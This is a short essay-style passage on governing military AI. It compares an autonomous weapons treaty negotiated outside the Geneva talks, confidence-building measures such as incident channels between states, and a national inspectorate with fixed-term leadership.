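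Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the Geneva talks and negotiate by majority vote. Governments frustrated with talks under the same convention did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The mine treaty led many countries to destroy their stockpiles, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European states that border Russia decided in 2025 to leave. An autonomous weapons treaty would likewise not bind the main producers if they stayed out, though it might still affect them through allies that refused to host or buy banned weapons.

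Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time may not be right for formal limits on AI, and recommend confidence-building measures for now. Governments would share information about their systems and cooperate on reducing accidents, without giving anything up. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September is one example. States can agree on such measures quickly, and the measures are useful even between enemies, but each government chooses what to disclose. In the racing model, knowing a rival's capabilities could make teams less careful. Governments would therefore do better to exchange testing methods and accident reports than details of their systems' capabilities.

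A country can regulate its own forces without a rival's agreement. It could create an inspectorate for military AI, similar to Britain's aviation authority, and give it security clearances, access to targeting records and the power to suspend a system's use. Such a body would not reassure an enemy, and a minister could weaken it by cutting its budget or replacing its head. To make that harder, the law could give the head a fixed term and require the inspectorate to report every suspension to the legislature.
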